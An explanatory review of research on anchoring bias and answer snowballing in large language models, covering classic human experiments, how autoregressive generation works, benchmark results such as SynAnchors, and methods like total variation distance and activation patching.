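# Anchoring effects and answer snowballing in large language models

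## What are anchoring and snowballing, and how does a language model reach an answer?

Anchoring is the shift of a judgement toward a number or answer seen beforehand. Psychologists have documented it in people since the 1970s, and researchers now report a similar shift in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Snowballing occurs when a false claim early in a model's response is followed by more false claims that support or build on it.

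To test for anchoring, Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, asked six small open models from the Llama and Qwen families questions such as "What was the age of Mahatma Gandhi when he died?" He was 78. One version of the prompt opened with "The slot machine stopped on 64", another gave the number as 79, and a control version contained only the question. The slot machine has no bearing on Gandhi's age at death, so a model unaffected by irrelevant text would treat all three versions alike. Across the study's 50 questions of this kind, the models' average estimate moved toward the slot-machine number in 82.5% of trials, compared with about half expected by chance.

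The best-known case of snowballing comes from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked it whether 9677 is a prime number. GPT-4 wrongly answered that it was not and offered the factorisation 13 × 745 as proof, but that product is 9685. Nobody had suggested to GPT-4 that 9677 was composite or divisible by 13, and in a separate session it rejected 13 as a factor. It made the arithmetic error only when supporting a wrong answer it had already given.

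### The wheel of fortune and two kinds of anchor

Research on this kind of anchoring goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they asked people to estimate percentages that few of them could have known, such as the share of African countries among the members of the United Nations. Before each estimate, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. The subjects first judged whether that number was higher or lower than the true percentage, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that received 10 and 45% in the group that received 65. Paying subjects for accurate answers did not reduce the effect.

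The anchoring index measures the strength of such an effect. It is the difference between the two median answers divided by the difference between the two anchors. For the wheel, it is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the choice of anchor made no difference to the median, and an index of 1 means the medians differed by as much as the anchors did.

Tversky and Kahneman held that people start from the number and adjust away from it too little. They thought the number could also come from a person's own calculation. In another demonstration, they gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same factors in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending sequence and 512 for the ascending one (the correct answer is 40,320). Their explanation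 was that the students multiplied the first few factors and extrapolated from the partial result, which is larger when the sequence starts at 8. Because the anchor was the students' own unfinished work, this is a closer human parallel to snowballing than the wheel is. The parallel is still imperfect, since a partial product is incomplete rather than false.

In the wheel experiment, the experimenters told the subjects to compare the number with the quantity, a step that later psychologists considered important. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, tested whether a meaningless number would still have an effect if nobody asked for the comparison. In their first study, 116 students took part in a sort of quiz show. Those in the anchoring conditions drew a slip of paper that always bore the number 1,930. Some compared it with the number of countries in the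 United Nations, others with the number of physicians in the local phone book, and all then estimated the number of UN countries. Students who had drawn the number guessed higher than students who had drawn none. Wilson and colleagues concluded from this and four further studies that an uninformative number can shift a judgement without any request to compare, provided that people pay it enough attention. They also concluded that people find the effect hard to avoid even after a warning. People who knew more about the subject were less susceptible.

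Experiments on language models also use both procedures. A comparison anchor is a number that the experimenter introduces by first asking whether the true value is higher or lower than it, as with the wheel. An incidental anchor is a number that has no bearing on the question and is mentioned without asking for a comparison. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds, under the names "semantic" and "numerical" anchoring. For a comparison anchor, the researchers asked a model how many fjords there are in Norway, added "Is it higher or lower than 2500?", and required a one-word reply, "Higher" or "Lower". They then repeated the question and asked for a figure, with the earlier exchange still in the model's context. For an incidental anchor, they began with the statement that the slot machine had stopped on 114, then asked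 a question such as the weight of a pelican. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) used the wheel's numbers, 10 as the low anchor and 65 as the high one, in a three-sentence prompt with a comparison question.

The two procedures differ in relevance and also in whether the model answers another question before it gives an estimate. When a model estimates the number of fjords, the context already contains the anchor of 2,500 and the model's own answer of "Higher" or "Lower". Both could contribute to an estimate close to 2,500. The slot-machine design avoids this complication because the model gives no answer before the estimate.

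### One token at a time

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the standard textbook of the field, gives the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the program picks "all", it adds that word to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The model now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. This loop, called autoregressive generation, repeats until the response is complete. At each step, all the text so far, including the user's prompt, is the context for the next token, and the part of the response already generated is the prefix.

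It follows that the probability of a whole response is a product of conditional probabilities. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the response. Then

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

In the textbook's example, the probability of continuing with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Each probability after the first depends on the tokens already chosen as well as on the prompt. If the program had picked "your" first, all the later probabilities would have been different.

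The model supplies only the probabilities, and a separate rule picks the token. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) defines greedy decoding as always taking the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" would follow "thanks for" about a third of the time. Raising a setting called temperature shifts probability toward less likely tokens, and setting it to 0 amounts to greedy decoding. GPT-4's output on 9677 came from greedy decoding, so an unlucky draw does not explain it.

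Researchers can also use the probabilities without having the model write anything. Owusu and Feldman did this with the question about Gandhi. They chose nine candidate answers between 64 and 79 and computed how probable each was as a continuation of the prompt. Multiplying the token probabilities would penalise longer candidates, because each additional token adds another factor below 1, so they averaged the logarithms of the probabilities instead. They then rescaled the nine scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and compared these with and without the sentence about the slot machine. This method detects small shifts that a handful of sampled answers would miss, but it restricts the model to the listed candidates, whereas a chatbot can give any answer when a user asks it the question.

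In ordinary use, the generation loop appends tokens and never deletes one. Once a response begins with "No", that word is part of the input for every later token. The model can still write that the answer was mistaken, as Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 do in a limited number of cases, but the error remains in the context. Beam search can avoid this by keeping several partial responses in parallel, so one with a bad opening can later be dropped in favor of another. Software around the model can also discard a draft and start again.

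The order of a response matters for the same reason. To establish that 9677 is prime, a person would try dividing it by one small prime after another. If a model begins its response with the answer, that answer is fixed before the model has written out any of these divisions, and the explanation then continues text that already contains the answer.

Training affects how a model uses its context, and experiments in this field cover three kinds of model. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, so it will continue a question, but not necessarily with an answer. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on instructions paired with suitable responses, so that it answers questions and carries on a conversation. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before its final answer, and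 many products hide this trace from the user. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family that contains all three, with the instruction-tuned and reasoning versions built on the same base models. A reasoning model can reason before giving a verdict, but its trace is also autoregressive, so an early mistake in the trace becomes context for later steps.

### Three situations to keep apart

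A language model processes an entire conversation as one sequence of tokens. The sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's question, any attached documents and the response so far, with markers separating the speakers. An early number or claim can therefore come from any of these sources, and nothing in the generation loop implies that each source will have the same effect.

The simplest case is a bare number in the prompt, as with Gandhi and the slot machine. Nobody proposes the number as an answer and it carries no information about the question, so any systematic shift toward it is a bias. The models that Owusu and Feldman scored had written nothing before giving their estimates, so the shift in those estimates cannot come from keeping them consistent with an earlier claim.

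A prompt can also contain an answer that someone else has given. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, studied models that grade texts on a scale from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt included a prior score that the experimenters had drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. The prompt presented this score as a genuine earlier evaluation, so the model could not tell that it was random. This makes the result harder to interpret than a result with a slot machine, because a real earlier score is often evidence about quality, and some movement toward it can be reasonable. The same difficulty arises in experiments with people. Wilson and colleagues are not surprised that estate agents' valuations of a house followed its listing price in one experiment, because listing prices are informative. When the suggested answer is the user's own opinion,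 the effect overlaps with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a view that the user has stated or implied.

In the remaining situation, the early error is a claim that the model itself made, such as GPT-4's verdict on 9677. Researchers usually measure whether the later claims are true, rather than how far an estimate is from an anchor. Counting the errors that follow the first one does not by itself show that the first caused them, because a question that a model gets wrong at the start is likely to be hard for that model, and further errors would be likely anyway.

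Real systems often mix these situations. The fjord question combines a number in the prompt with a verdict by the model. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that a prior score in a grading system may come from an earlier round of self-evaluation, in which case the suggested answer is the model's own claim.

Two explanations dominate the literature. The first, which Huang et al. and Owusu and Feldman adopt in their introductions, is that models absorb human biases, including anchoring, from the human-written text they are trained on. The second, autoregressive commitment, is that a model keeps to an early claim because that claim is now part of the text it must continue.

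## How far do numbers in the prompt move a model's estimates?

Measurements of anchoring in language models range from no effect to estimates that follow the anchor almost completely. Models differ, but much of this range comes from the questions researchers asked and how they scored the answers.

### The anchoring index as a formula

Most of these studies use the anchoring index, introduced above with the wheel of fortune, or something close to it:

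anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

In an invented example, a researcher asks a model how many bridges a city has, 100 times after an anchor of 500 and 100 times after an anchor of 2,500. The median estimates are 700 and 1,300. The anchoring index is (1,300 − 700) / (2,500 − 500) = 0.3, so the difference between the median estimates is 30% of the difference between the anchors.

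The index does not depend on the true number of bridges, so a model can have an index of 0 and be badly wrong, or an index of 0.3 and be roughly right on average. It also does not depend on the answer the model would have given without an anchor. If that answer were 1,250, the low anchor would have moved the median by 550 and the high anchor by 50, but the index would still be 0.3. A negative index means the higher anchor produced lower estimates. An index above 1 means the estimates ended up further apart than the anchors.

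The index also depends on the scale. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, replaces each estimate and each anchor with its natural logarithm, so the index compares ratios instead of differences. On this scale, a move from 10 to 20 counts as much as a move from 1,000 to 2,000. For the bridges, the logarithmic index is ln(1,300/700) / ln(2,500/500), or about 0.38, compared with 0.30 on the original scale.

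### The SynAnchors benchmark

The broadest test using ordinary factual questions is SynAnchors, the dataset that contains the fjord and pelican questions. Huang and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It has 60 questions with comparison anchors and 40 with incidental anchors. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated candidate questions from human-written examples. Human annotators then filtered the candidates and looked up the true values.

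The annotators wanted questions that models were unlikely to have memorised, so they asked how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter, for example, rather than how tall it is. Some of the comparison questions have no factual answer, such as how much the model would pay for a movie ticket. The comparison anchors lie between half and twice the true value. For example, the world's avocado growers use 6.9 billion cubic metres of water a year, and the anchors for that question are 3.65 and 10.85 billion. The incidental anchors can be much further from the true value. The Eiffel Tower question, whose answer is 15 cm, comes after a statement that a phone has 514 notifications.

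For each comparison question, Huang and colleagues sampled 100 answers after the high anchor and 100 after the low one. They counted the question as anchored if the two sets of answers differed significantly in a t-test (p < 0.05) and the anchoring index exceeded 0.4.

An incidental question has only one anchor, so the index does not apply. The researchers instead sampled 100 answers with the anchor and 100 without it, and paired them. For each pair, they divided the absolute difference between the two answers by the unanchored answer, then averaged the results to get what they called the relative error. They counted a question as anchored if a paired t-test gave p < 0.05 and the relative error exceeded 0.2.

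The table gives the results of Huang and colleagues for all eleven models.

| Model | Mean index, comparison anchors | Comparison questions anchored | Mean relative error, incidental anchors | Incidental questions anchored | All questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.500 | 50.0% | 0.540 | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 0.623 | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.606 | 63.0% | 0.230 | 34.2% | 51.1% |
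| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.590 | 58.6% | 0.299 | 36.8% | 46.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.389 | 38.5% | 0.332 | 45.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 43.3% | 0.233 | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 0.164 | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 0.270 | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 0.114 | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 0.112 | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking mode) | 0.321 | 33.3% | 0.080 | 5.0% | 22.0% |

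Larger models did better than small ones, and the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, did best. Comparison anchors still affected every model, while incidental anchors had little effect on the strongest ones. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table shows how anchoring changed across older models but does not cover the leading systems of 2026.

The order at the top of the ranking is uncertain because only a few questions separate the models. Qwen3 was anchored on 22 of 100 questions (22.0%), DeepSeek-R1 on 25 of 100 (25.0%), and GPT-4o on 27 of 99 (27.3%). Qwen3 ranks ahead of DeepSeek-R1 only because it was anchored on fewer incidental questions; it was anchored on one more comparison question. To save money, the researchers also took only 30 samples per comparison question from Qwen3, which makes a significant difference on those questions harder to detect.

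The figure for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, is weaker still. Huang and colleagues left out any question with fewer than 30 usable answers in a group, and the small models often failed to give a usable number. The three percentages for Qwen2.5-0.5B are consistent only if it was scored on 36 incidental questions and just two of the 60 comparison questions, so its 60.5% comes almost entirely from incidental anchors. By the same arithmetic, Falcon3-7B was scored on 26 comparison questions and Phi-3.5-mini on 29. The models were therefore scored on different subsets of the test, and the questions that a weak model answers with a usable number may not be typical.

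### What the SynAnchors scores can hide

Huang and colleagues use the absolute value of the index because, they explain, some models shifted in the opposite direction on a few questions and negative values would distort the average. But a shift away from the anchor is evidence against anchoring, and the absolute value counts it as evidence for anchoring. If one question has an index of 0.5 and another has −0.5, the signed average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 0.5. Small random differences between the two medians also raise the average, because they can no longer cancel out. How much this inflates the average depends on how many shifts were reversed, which the table does not report separately.

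The threshold of 0.4, by contrast, lowers the count of anchored questions, because a question with an index of 0.35 counts as unanchored however reliable the shift. The 78% of questions on which Qwen3 was classed as unanchored may therefore include many on which the anchor had a moderate effect. Statistical significance is an easier requirement to meet, since 100 samples per condition can reveal quite small shifts. The researchers also discarded the highest 15% and the lowest 15% of answers before running the t-tests. Unless the test corrects for this, it understates how much the answers vary and makes significance easier to reach.

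The relative error has a more serious problem, because ordinary variation between samples raises it even when the anchor has no effect. Suppose a model answers 10 half the time and 15 half the time, with or without an anchor. If anchored and unanchored answers are paired at random, half the pairs match and have an error of 0. In a quarter of the pairs, the anchored answer is 15 and the unanchored answer is 10, which gives an error of 0.5. In the remaining quarter, the answers are reversed and the error is 0.33. The average error is 0.21, above the threshold for anchoring.

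The t-test would usually keep a question from counting as anchored if its two sets of answers have the same average, but it does not correct the mean relative errors in the table. Llama-3.2-1B has a mean of 0.623 and GPT-4o 0.114, but part of that gap may only reflect how consistently each model answers the same question. Comparing two sets of unanchored answers would measure this variation, but the published table doesn't include that baseline.

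The relative error also doesn't record direction. If the 514 phone notifications led a model to lower its estimate for the Eiffel Tower from 15 cm to 11 cm, away from the anchor, the relative error would be 0.27 and the question could count as anchored. Owusu and Feldman measured movement toward the slot-machine number, so their result is better evidence that the anchor draws estimates toward it. A high rate on their measure can be consistent with a low rate on SynAnchors, because they count even a tiny increase in the probability of answers near the anchor, while SynAnchors requires the answer itself to change by at least a fifth.

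Huang and colleagues cite a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for the index in people, and conclude that most of the models are as anchored as humans or more so. Their own figures give this limited support. Five of the eleven models fall below 0.4: Falcon3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Only Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B exceed 0.6. The three most capable models in the test are all below the human range, even though the absolute value can only raise their averages. (A cap of 1.0 on the index for any single question may lower them somewhat.)

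### Budgets, prices and lengths of strings

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) found a different ranking. It tested 20 models for 30 biases, using decisions that a manager might face. In the anchoring test, the model chose how much of a resource to allocate, such as a budget for promoting a service on social media, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The anchored version first asked whether the manager intended to allocate more than a given percentage, for example 87%. The researchers created 1,000 such tests from 200 scenarios and ran each model at temperature 0.

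Their score is the unanchored answer's distance from a reference point minus the anchored answer's distance, divided by the larger of the two. If the anchor is that reference point and sits at 90%, a model that allocates 40% without it and 60% with it has distances of 50 and 30, so its score is (50 − 30) / 50 = 0.4. Movement away from the anchor gives a negative score, which lowers the average. A program that chose options at random scored 0.00, so noise alone does not produce apparent anchoring on this measure.

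The 20 models averaged 0.39. Claude 3 Haiku scored highest, at 0.67, followed by Llama 3.1 70B at 0.64 and Qwen2.5 72B at 0.63. WizardLM-2 7B scored lowest, at −0.05. Larger models were not less anchored in this test. GPT-4o scored 0.60 and the smaller GPT-4o mini 0.40, although GPT-4o was the less anchored of the two on SynAnchors. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest mean index in SynAnchors but scored only 0.15 in the management test. That low score may reflect difficulty doing the task more than resistance to anchoring, because the model failed to choose an option in a third of all the tests that Malberg and colleagues gave it.

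Lou and Sun, in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), also found that stronger models can be more susceptible to anchoring. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, using facts and expert opinions as hints. According to Jhang's summary, anchoring persisted in the stronger GPT models despite step-by-step reasoning or an instruction to ignore the hint. However, an expert's opinion can be real evidence, like an earlier score in a grading prompt, so a larger shift may only mean that the stronger models are better at recognising information they should use.

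Other researchers found little or no anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports a pricing test on five models, with 20 runs per model in each of two anchoring conditions. The anchoring index was 13.12% for GPT-4o and 5.67% for GPT-4.5, or about 0.13 and 0.06 on the scale used above. The other three models each gave the same answer in every run in both conditions.

A result of this kind could mean that the model is immune to anchors, but repeating a question 20 times adds little information when the model always gives the same answer. If that answer is a round price, an anchor could make nearby prices more probable without changing the answer. The log-probability method described earlier can detect such a change. *Anchors in the Machine* uses that method on six open models and reports mostly positive anchoring effects, though their size varied substantially between models.

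The clearest reversed result comes from an older model, OpenAI's GPT-3 (version text-davinci-003), which Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge tested in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023). They reasoned that the model already knew the answers to the usual questions, such as the number of countries in Africa, and that an anchor doesn't sway someone who knows the answer. So they asked it for the length of a random string of 40 to 60 symbols, which it could estimate but not count exactly. They posed the question as a line of computer code for the model to complete.

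In the first version, an earlier line of the code set an unrelated variable to a small number (10 to 29) or a large one (71 to 90). The second version had two such variables. In the third and fourth versions, the anchors were the correct lengths of one or two other strings, which the code displayed in full. Each version had 840 queries, and the researchers recorded the most probable answer to each.

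| Anchor in the code | Mean estimate after small anchors | Mean estimate after large anchors |
|---|---|---|
| One unrelated variable | 41.50 | 41.28 |
| Two unrelated variables | 41.08 | 39.90 |
| Length of one other string | 45.78 | 42.04 |
| Lengths of two other strings | 48.86 | 46.31 |

The difference in the first version was not statistically significant. In the other three, large anchors produced significantly lower estimates than small ones, although in the second version the gap was only about one symbol. The small and large anchors were 61 apart on average, so even the largest reversal gives an index of about −0.06 (calculated from means instead of medians).

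Shaki and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 does not show the anchoring effect, but their design limits that conclusion. A variable that the rest of the code never uses is easy to disregard, and GPT-3's training data included a lot of code in which such variables did not affect the next line. The other strings differ from the unused variable because they are worked examples with correct answers. After seeing a string of 80 symbols with its true length, the model could compare the two strings and judge that the target was shorter. This sensible use of the example could push its estimate away from the anchor.

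The same researchers could not reproduce the anchoring effect from an earlier study, *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022), by Jones and Steinhardt. That study, one of the first on the subject, used anchoring to find ways to make code-writing models fail. According to Huang and colleagues, it measured the effect mainly as a drop in functional accuracy. This shows that a misleading prompt made the model's output worse, but not how far an estimate moved toward a number, so the two sets of results are difficult to compare.

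### Does the model already know the answer?

Three of these studies tested GPT-4o, with scores of about 0.13 for prices, 0.34 for obscure facts and 0.60 for budgets. The studies used different formulas and possibly different versions of the model, but their questions also differed in how much GPT-4o could know about the answer. Bose (2026) varied this factor directly in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, which measured anchoring in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Some questions were about real general-knowledge quantities, and others were about commodities that Bose had invented so that no training text could contain the answer.

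The median index was exactly 0 for the real quantities and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented ones, where the model's estimates followed the anchors almost one for one. Bose gives a figure of about 0.49 for people. Averaging over the two kinds of question would have produced a moderate score that didn't describe the model's behaviour on either.

Bose also tested whether the model was reproducing an experiment described in its training data. Psychology textbooks describe the wheel of fortune experiment and its results, so a model could reproduce the expected pattern without any general tendency to anchor. Half the prompts therefore told the model that it was taking part in a study of anchoring bias, and the other half presented the same questions as routine estimation. The label made no important difference to anchoring, although the model could respond to such labels. In the same study,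 the label raised gpt-oss-120B's conformity to a group's wrong answers from 0% to 83.3% on the textbook version of that task.

The near-total effect on invented quantities may not be a bias. Someone who has never heard of a commodity and sees one number beside it has no better basis for an estimate. Bose describes the pattern as equally consistent with rational use of the only available signal. The anchoring result also comes from a single model, so the contrast between 0 and roughly 1 may not hold for other models.

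Even so, the distinction explains several of the conflicts. Huang and colleagues selected obscure questions, which should produce more anchoring than familiar ones. Larger models know more obscure facts, which would explain why GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini on SynAnchors. Malberg and colleagues asked for budget allocations that have no correct answer, so wider knowledge offers little protection from anchoring. Owusu and Feldman relate a model's susceptibility to its confidence, which is not quite the same as its knowledge.

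### Numbers that carry information

Even when a model has no answer of its own, how far it should move toward an anchor depends on what the anchor means. A person would rarely ask "Do you intend to allocate more than 87%?" unless 87% were a serious possibility. The comparison anchors in SynAnchors are similar, and all of them are within a factor of two of the truth, so a model that treated them as hints would often improve its estimates. Incidental anchors, such as the number of phone notifications, give no such hint, which may be why they affected the stronger models so much less.

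The same difficulty appears with newer models. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) reports an experiment in which models looked for language errors in short passages from a collection of essays with corrections. Each passage contained three to seven marked errors. When the prompt supplied an error count, the models' own counts moved by very different amounts. The index was 1.928 for GPT-5.4 and 1.073 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but at most 0.120 for Gemini 3.1.

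GPT-5.4's count changed by almost twice as much as the number in the prompt. A simple pull toward an anchor cannot explain this, because it would leave the index at or below 1. The model may instead treat the supplied count as an instruction about how strict to be. Whether an awkward phrase is an error is partly a matter of judgement, and a model that expects many errors may start to mark borderline cases. The paper also warns that a low index is not clear evidence that a model resists anchoring, because a model that reported five errors in every passage would have an index of 0 without examining the text.

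Claude Opus 4.8, running with high reasoning effort, also responded to numbers in the prompt. *Value Leakage* (2026) studies whether a model's values influence its factual estimates. Its "Donation Bet" questions include a threshold and make one side of it the good outcome. One check replaced the usual median threshold with the 20th or the 80th percentile. When answers below the threshold were good, Claude's estimates were usually much higher with the 80th-percentile threshold than with the 20th, which the researchers call strong anchoring.

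The stakes alone could also explain why the two sets of answers differ. If Claude favoured the good outcome, it would have to give a low estimate to get below the 20th percentile, but most ordinary estimates would already be below the 80th. The result still shows that a number in the prompt can move a recent reasoning model's estimates a long way, which weakens any expectation that reasoning makes estimates independent of the prompt. Jhang notes that Takenami and colleagues (2025) found less anchoring in reasoning models during simulated price negotiations, in line with SynAnchors.

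Jhang's experiment separates the effect of a number from the effect of the information it carries by holding the number fixed and changing only its stated source. It uses 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. The anchors are the true value divided by 1.5 (low) or multiplied by 1.5 (high). In one condition, the prompt attributes the anchor to an unrelated random-number generator and asks whether the true value is higher or lower. In the other, it attributes the same number to a "reliable reference source". The models include GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all from 2026. According to Jhang, AnchorBench, a benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues (2026), draws a related distinction between plausible and irrelevant anchors.

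Jhang calculates the logarithmic index for each source and subtracts the index for random numbers from the index for reliable ones. The index keeps its sign, so shifts away from the number count against anchoring. A large difference would mean that the model distinguishes credible numbers from arbitrary ones. If a model shifted equally toward both, the difference would be 0, and its shift toward the random number would be a bias. The difference would also be 0 if a model could already produce the exact answer and didn't shift toward either number, so telling these cases apart requires both indices.

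## When does an anchor take hold, and what happens inside the model?

Bose's results suggest that a model resists an anchor when it already has an answer of its own. Owusu and Feldman tried to find out whether this resistance depends on how sure the model is or on how close its answers are to the truth on average, since a model can have either without the other.

### Certainty and accuracy

The study took its 50 questions and their anchors from a database of anchoring experiments on people. It tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B in three versions each: base, instruction-tuned and distilled. Distillation trains a smaller model on the output of a stronger one, in this case the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

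For each question, the researchers first measured how a model divided its probability among the nine candidate answers without an anchor in the prompt. They used the highest of the nine probabilities as the measure of the model's certainty. They measured accuracy as the distance between the true value and the probability-weighted average of the candidates.

They then added the slot-machine sentence and measured the change with the total variation distance (TVD):

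TVD = ½ × Σ |P(yᵢ | no anchor) − P(yᵢ | anchor)|

The sum runs over all the candidates. In an invented example with three candidates, a model gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 without the anchor and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 with it. The absolute differences are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15. The TVD is half their sum, 0.15, meaning that 15% of the probability has moved between answers. A TVD of 0 means that the anchor did not change the probabilities.

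Across the study's 600 measurements, the TVD was about 0.04 lower on average when certainty was one standard deviation higher. Once the regression included certainty, accuracy had no significant effect (p = 0.48). Owusu and Feldman conclude that confidently wrong models resist anchors just as well as accurate ones. The main results held when they expanded the set to 99 questions. In separate regressions for each model, accuracy was significant only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

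The finding about accuracy is weaker than it looks, because the nine candidates limit how wrong a model can be. For Gandhi's age at death, they range from 64 to 79. A model that gave each candidate the same probability would have a weighted average of 73, only five years from the correct 78, so it would score as fairly accurate. Some of the cases that appear accurate but uncertain may therefore be ones where the model has no knowledge of the answer.

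Certainty predicted resistance more strongly in the instruction-tuned and distilled models than in the base models, where the relation was close to zero when the data were pooled. Within each base model, more certain answers did move less, although the relation was only marginally significant for Qwen. The researchers suggest that pooling hides the relation because the two base models express confidence on different scales.

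The scoring rule may add to this mismatch, because averaging the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens flattens the distribution when answers take several tokens. If two answers of two tokens each have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, averaging and then normalizing gives 0.75 and 0.25. A model that splits numbers into more tokens would therefore look less certain than one that uses fewer, even if both strongly preferred the same answer.

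### How much of the relation comes from the measure?

A probability near 0 or 1 has little room to change, so the TVD might be smaller for confident answers even if the anchor affected every answer equally. Converting each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), makes this easy to check. The log-odds are 0 for a probability of 50% and about 2.94 for 95%.

Suppose an anchor lowers the log-odds of the model's preferred answer by 0.5 on every question. An answer at 50% falls to about 38%, and an answer at 95% falls to about 92%. If there are only two candidate answers, the TVD is about 0.12 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. The model therefore appears four times as susceptible when it is uncertain, even though the anchor shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both cases.

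The measure itself may therefore account for some of the relation between certainty and resistance. It could also explain why accuracy made no difference, since a given shift in log-odds changes a 95% probability equally little whether the answer is right or wrong. A regression on changes in log-odds would show whether anchors also have a weaker effect on confident models, but the published regressions use the TVD.

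The cause matters less if the goal is only to predict which answers an anchor is likely to change. An answer at 92% is still the model's most probable answer, while one that has fallen from 50% to 38% may no longer be. The model's certainty therefore helps predict which answers will change, whatever the cause. The arithmetic is a problem only for the paper's stronger claim that resistance is a structural property of a concentrated distribution.

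### High and low anchors

High anchors changed the distributions more than low ones in all six models, and the difference was significant in four. It was largest in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the TVD was about 0.13 higher for high anchors.

The TVD does not measure direction, so Owusu and Feldman also checked whether the weighted average moved toward the anchor. In the base models, it did so in at least 92% of trials for both high and low anchors. In the instruction-tuned models, it moved toward high anchors in 78% (Llama) and 86% (Qwen) of trials, but toward low anchors in only 64% (Llama) and 50% (Qwen), and the 50% is no better than chance. With low anchors, the sentence about the slot machine changed Qwen's answers without drawing them toward the number, and the researchers say the TVD may be capturing general instability there.

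Such disturbances are hard to separate from anchoring because the control prompt omits the whole slot-machine sentence, not only the number. The anchors are also at unequal distances from the truth. For the question about Gandhi's age at death, the low anchor is 14 years below the true value and the high anchor is one year above it. Another question in the database has a true value of 27 days and anchors of 15 and 49. The choice of numbers could explain some of the asymmetry.

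### Activation patching

To find out how an anchor affects an answer, researchers have to look at the model's internal computation. Models such as Llama and Qwen are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers and revise these lists in a series of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's list separately. The values these parts compute are called activations. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next token.

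Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with those from another run and measures how much the prediction changes. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) calls it a foundational technique for locating the components that affect a model's output. Huang and colleagues applied a form of it called causal tracing to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using six comparison questions and four incidental ones from SynAnchors. They chose these ten at random from the questions on which their earlier test had found anchoring.

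Causal tracing takes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the normal prompt, for example the fjord question with its anchor of 2,500, and the researchers save all the activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the representations of selected tokens, including the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", the subject of the question and the model's one-word reply. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. If this brings the prediction closer to the clean run's, the activation carried information that the model used.

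To measure the recovery, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ:

recovery = D(clean ‖ corrupted) − D(clean ‖ restored)

If noise produces a divergence of 2.0 and restoring one activation reduces it to 0.5, the recovery is 1.5. Repeating this measurement for each selected token at each layer shows where information about that token affects the answer.

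On comparison questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" had clear effects in the attention parts. These effects were not much larger than those of the subject in the second question, which a model needs in order to answer at all. The anchor-related tokens mattered less in the feed-forward networks. Their effects appeared only before the middle layers, and the researchers conclude that anchoring is "shallow". They link it to an early stage in which a model combines tokens into meaningful units. Incidental anchors produced a similar but weaker pattern.

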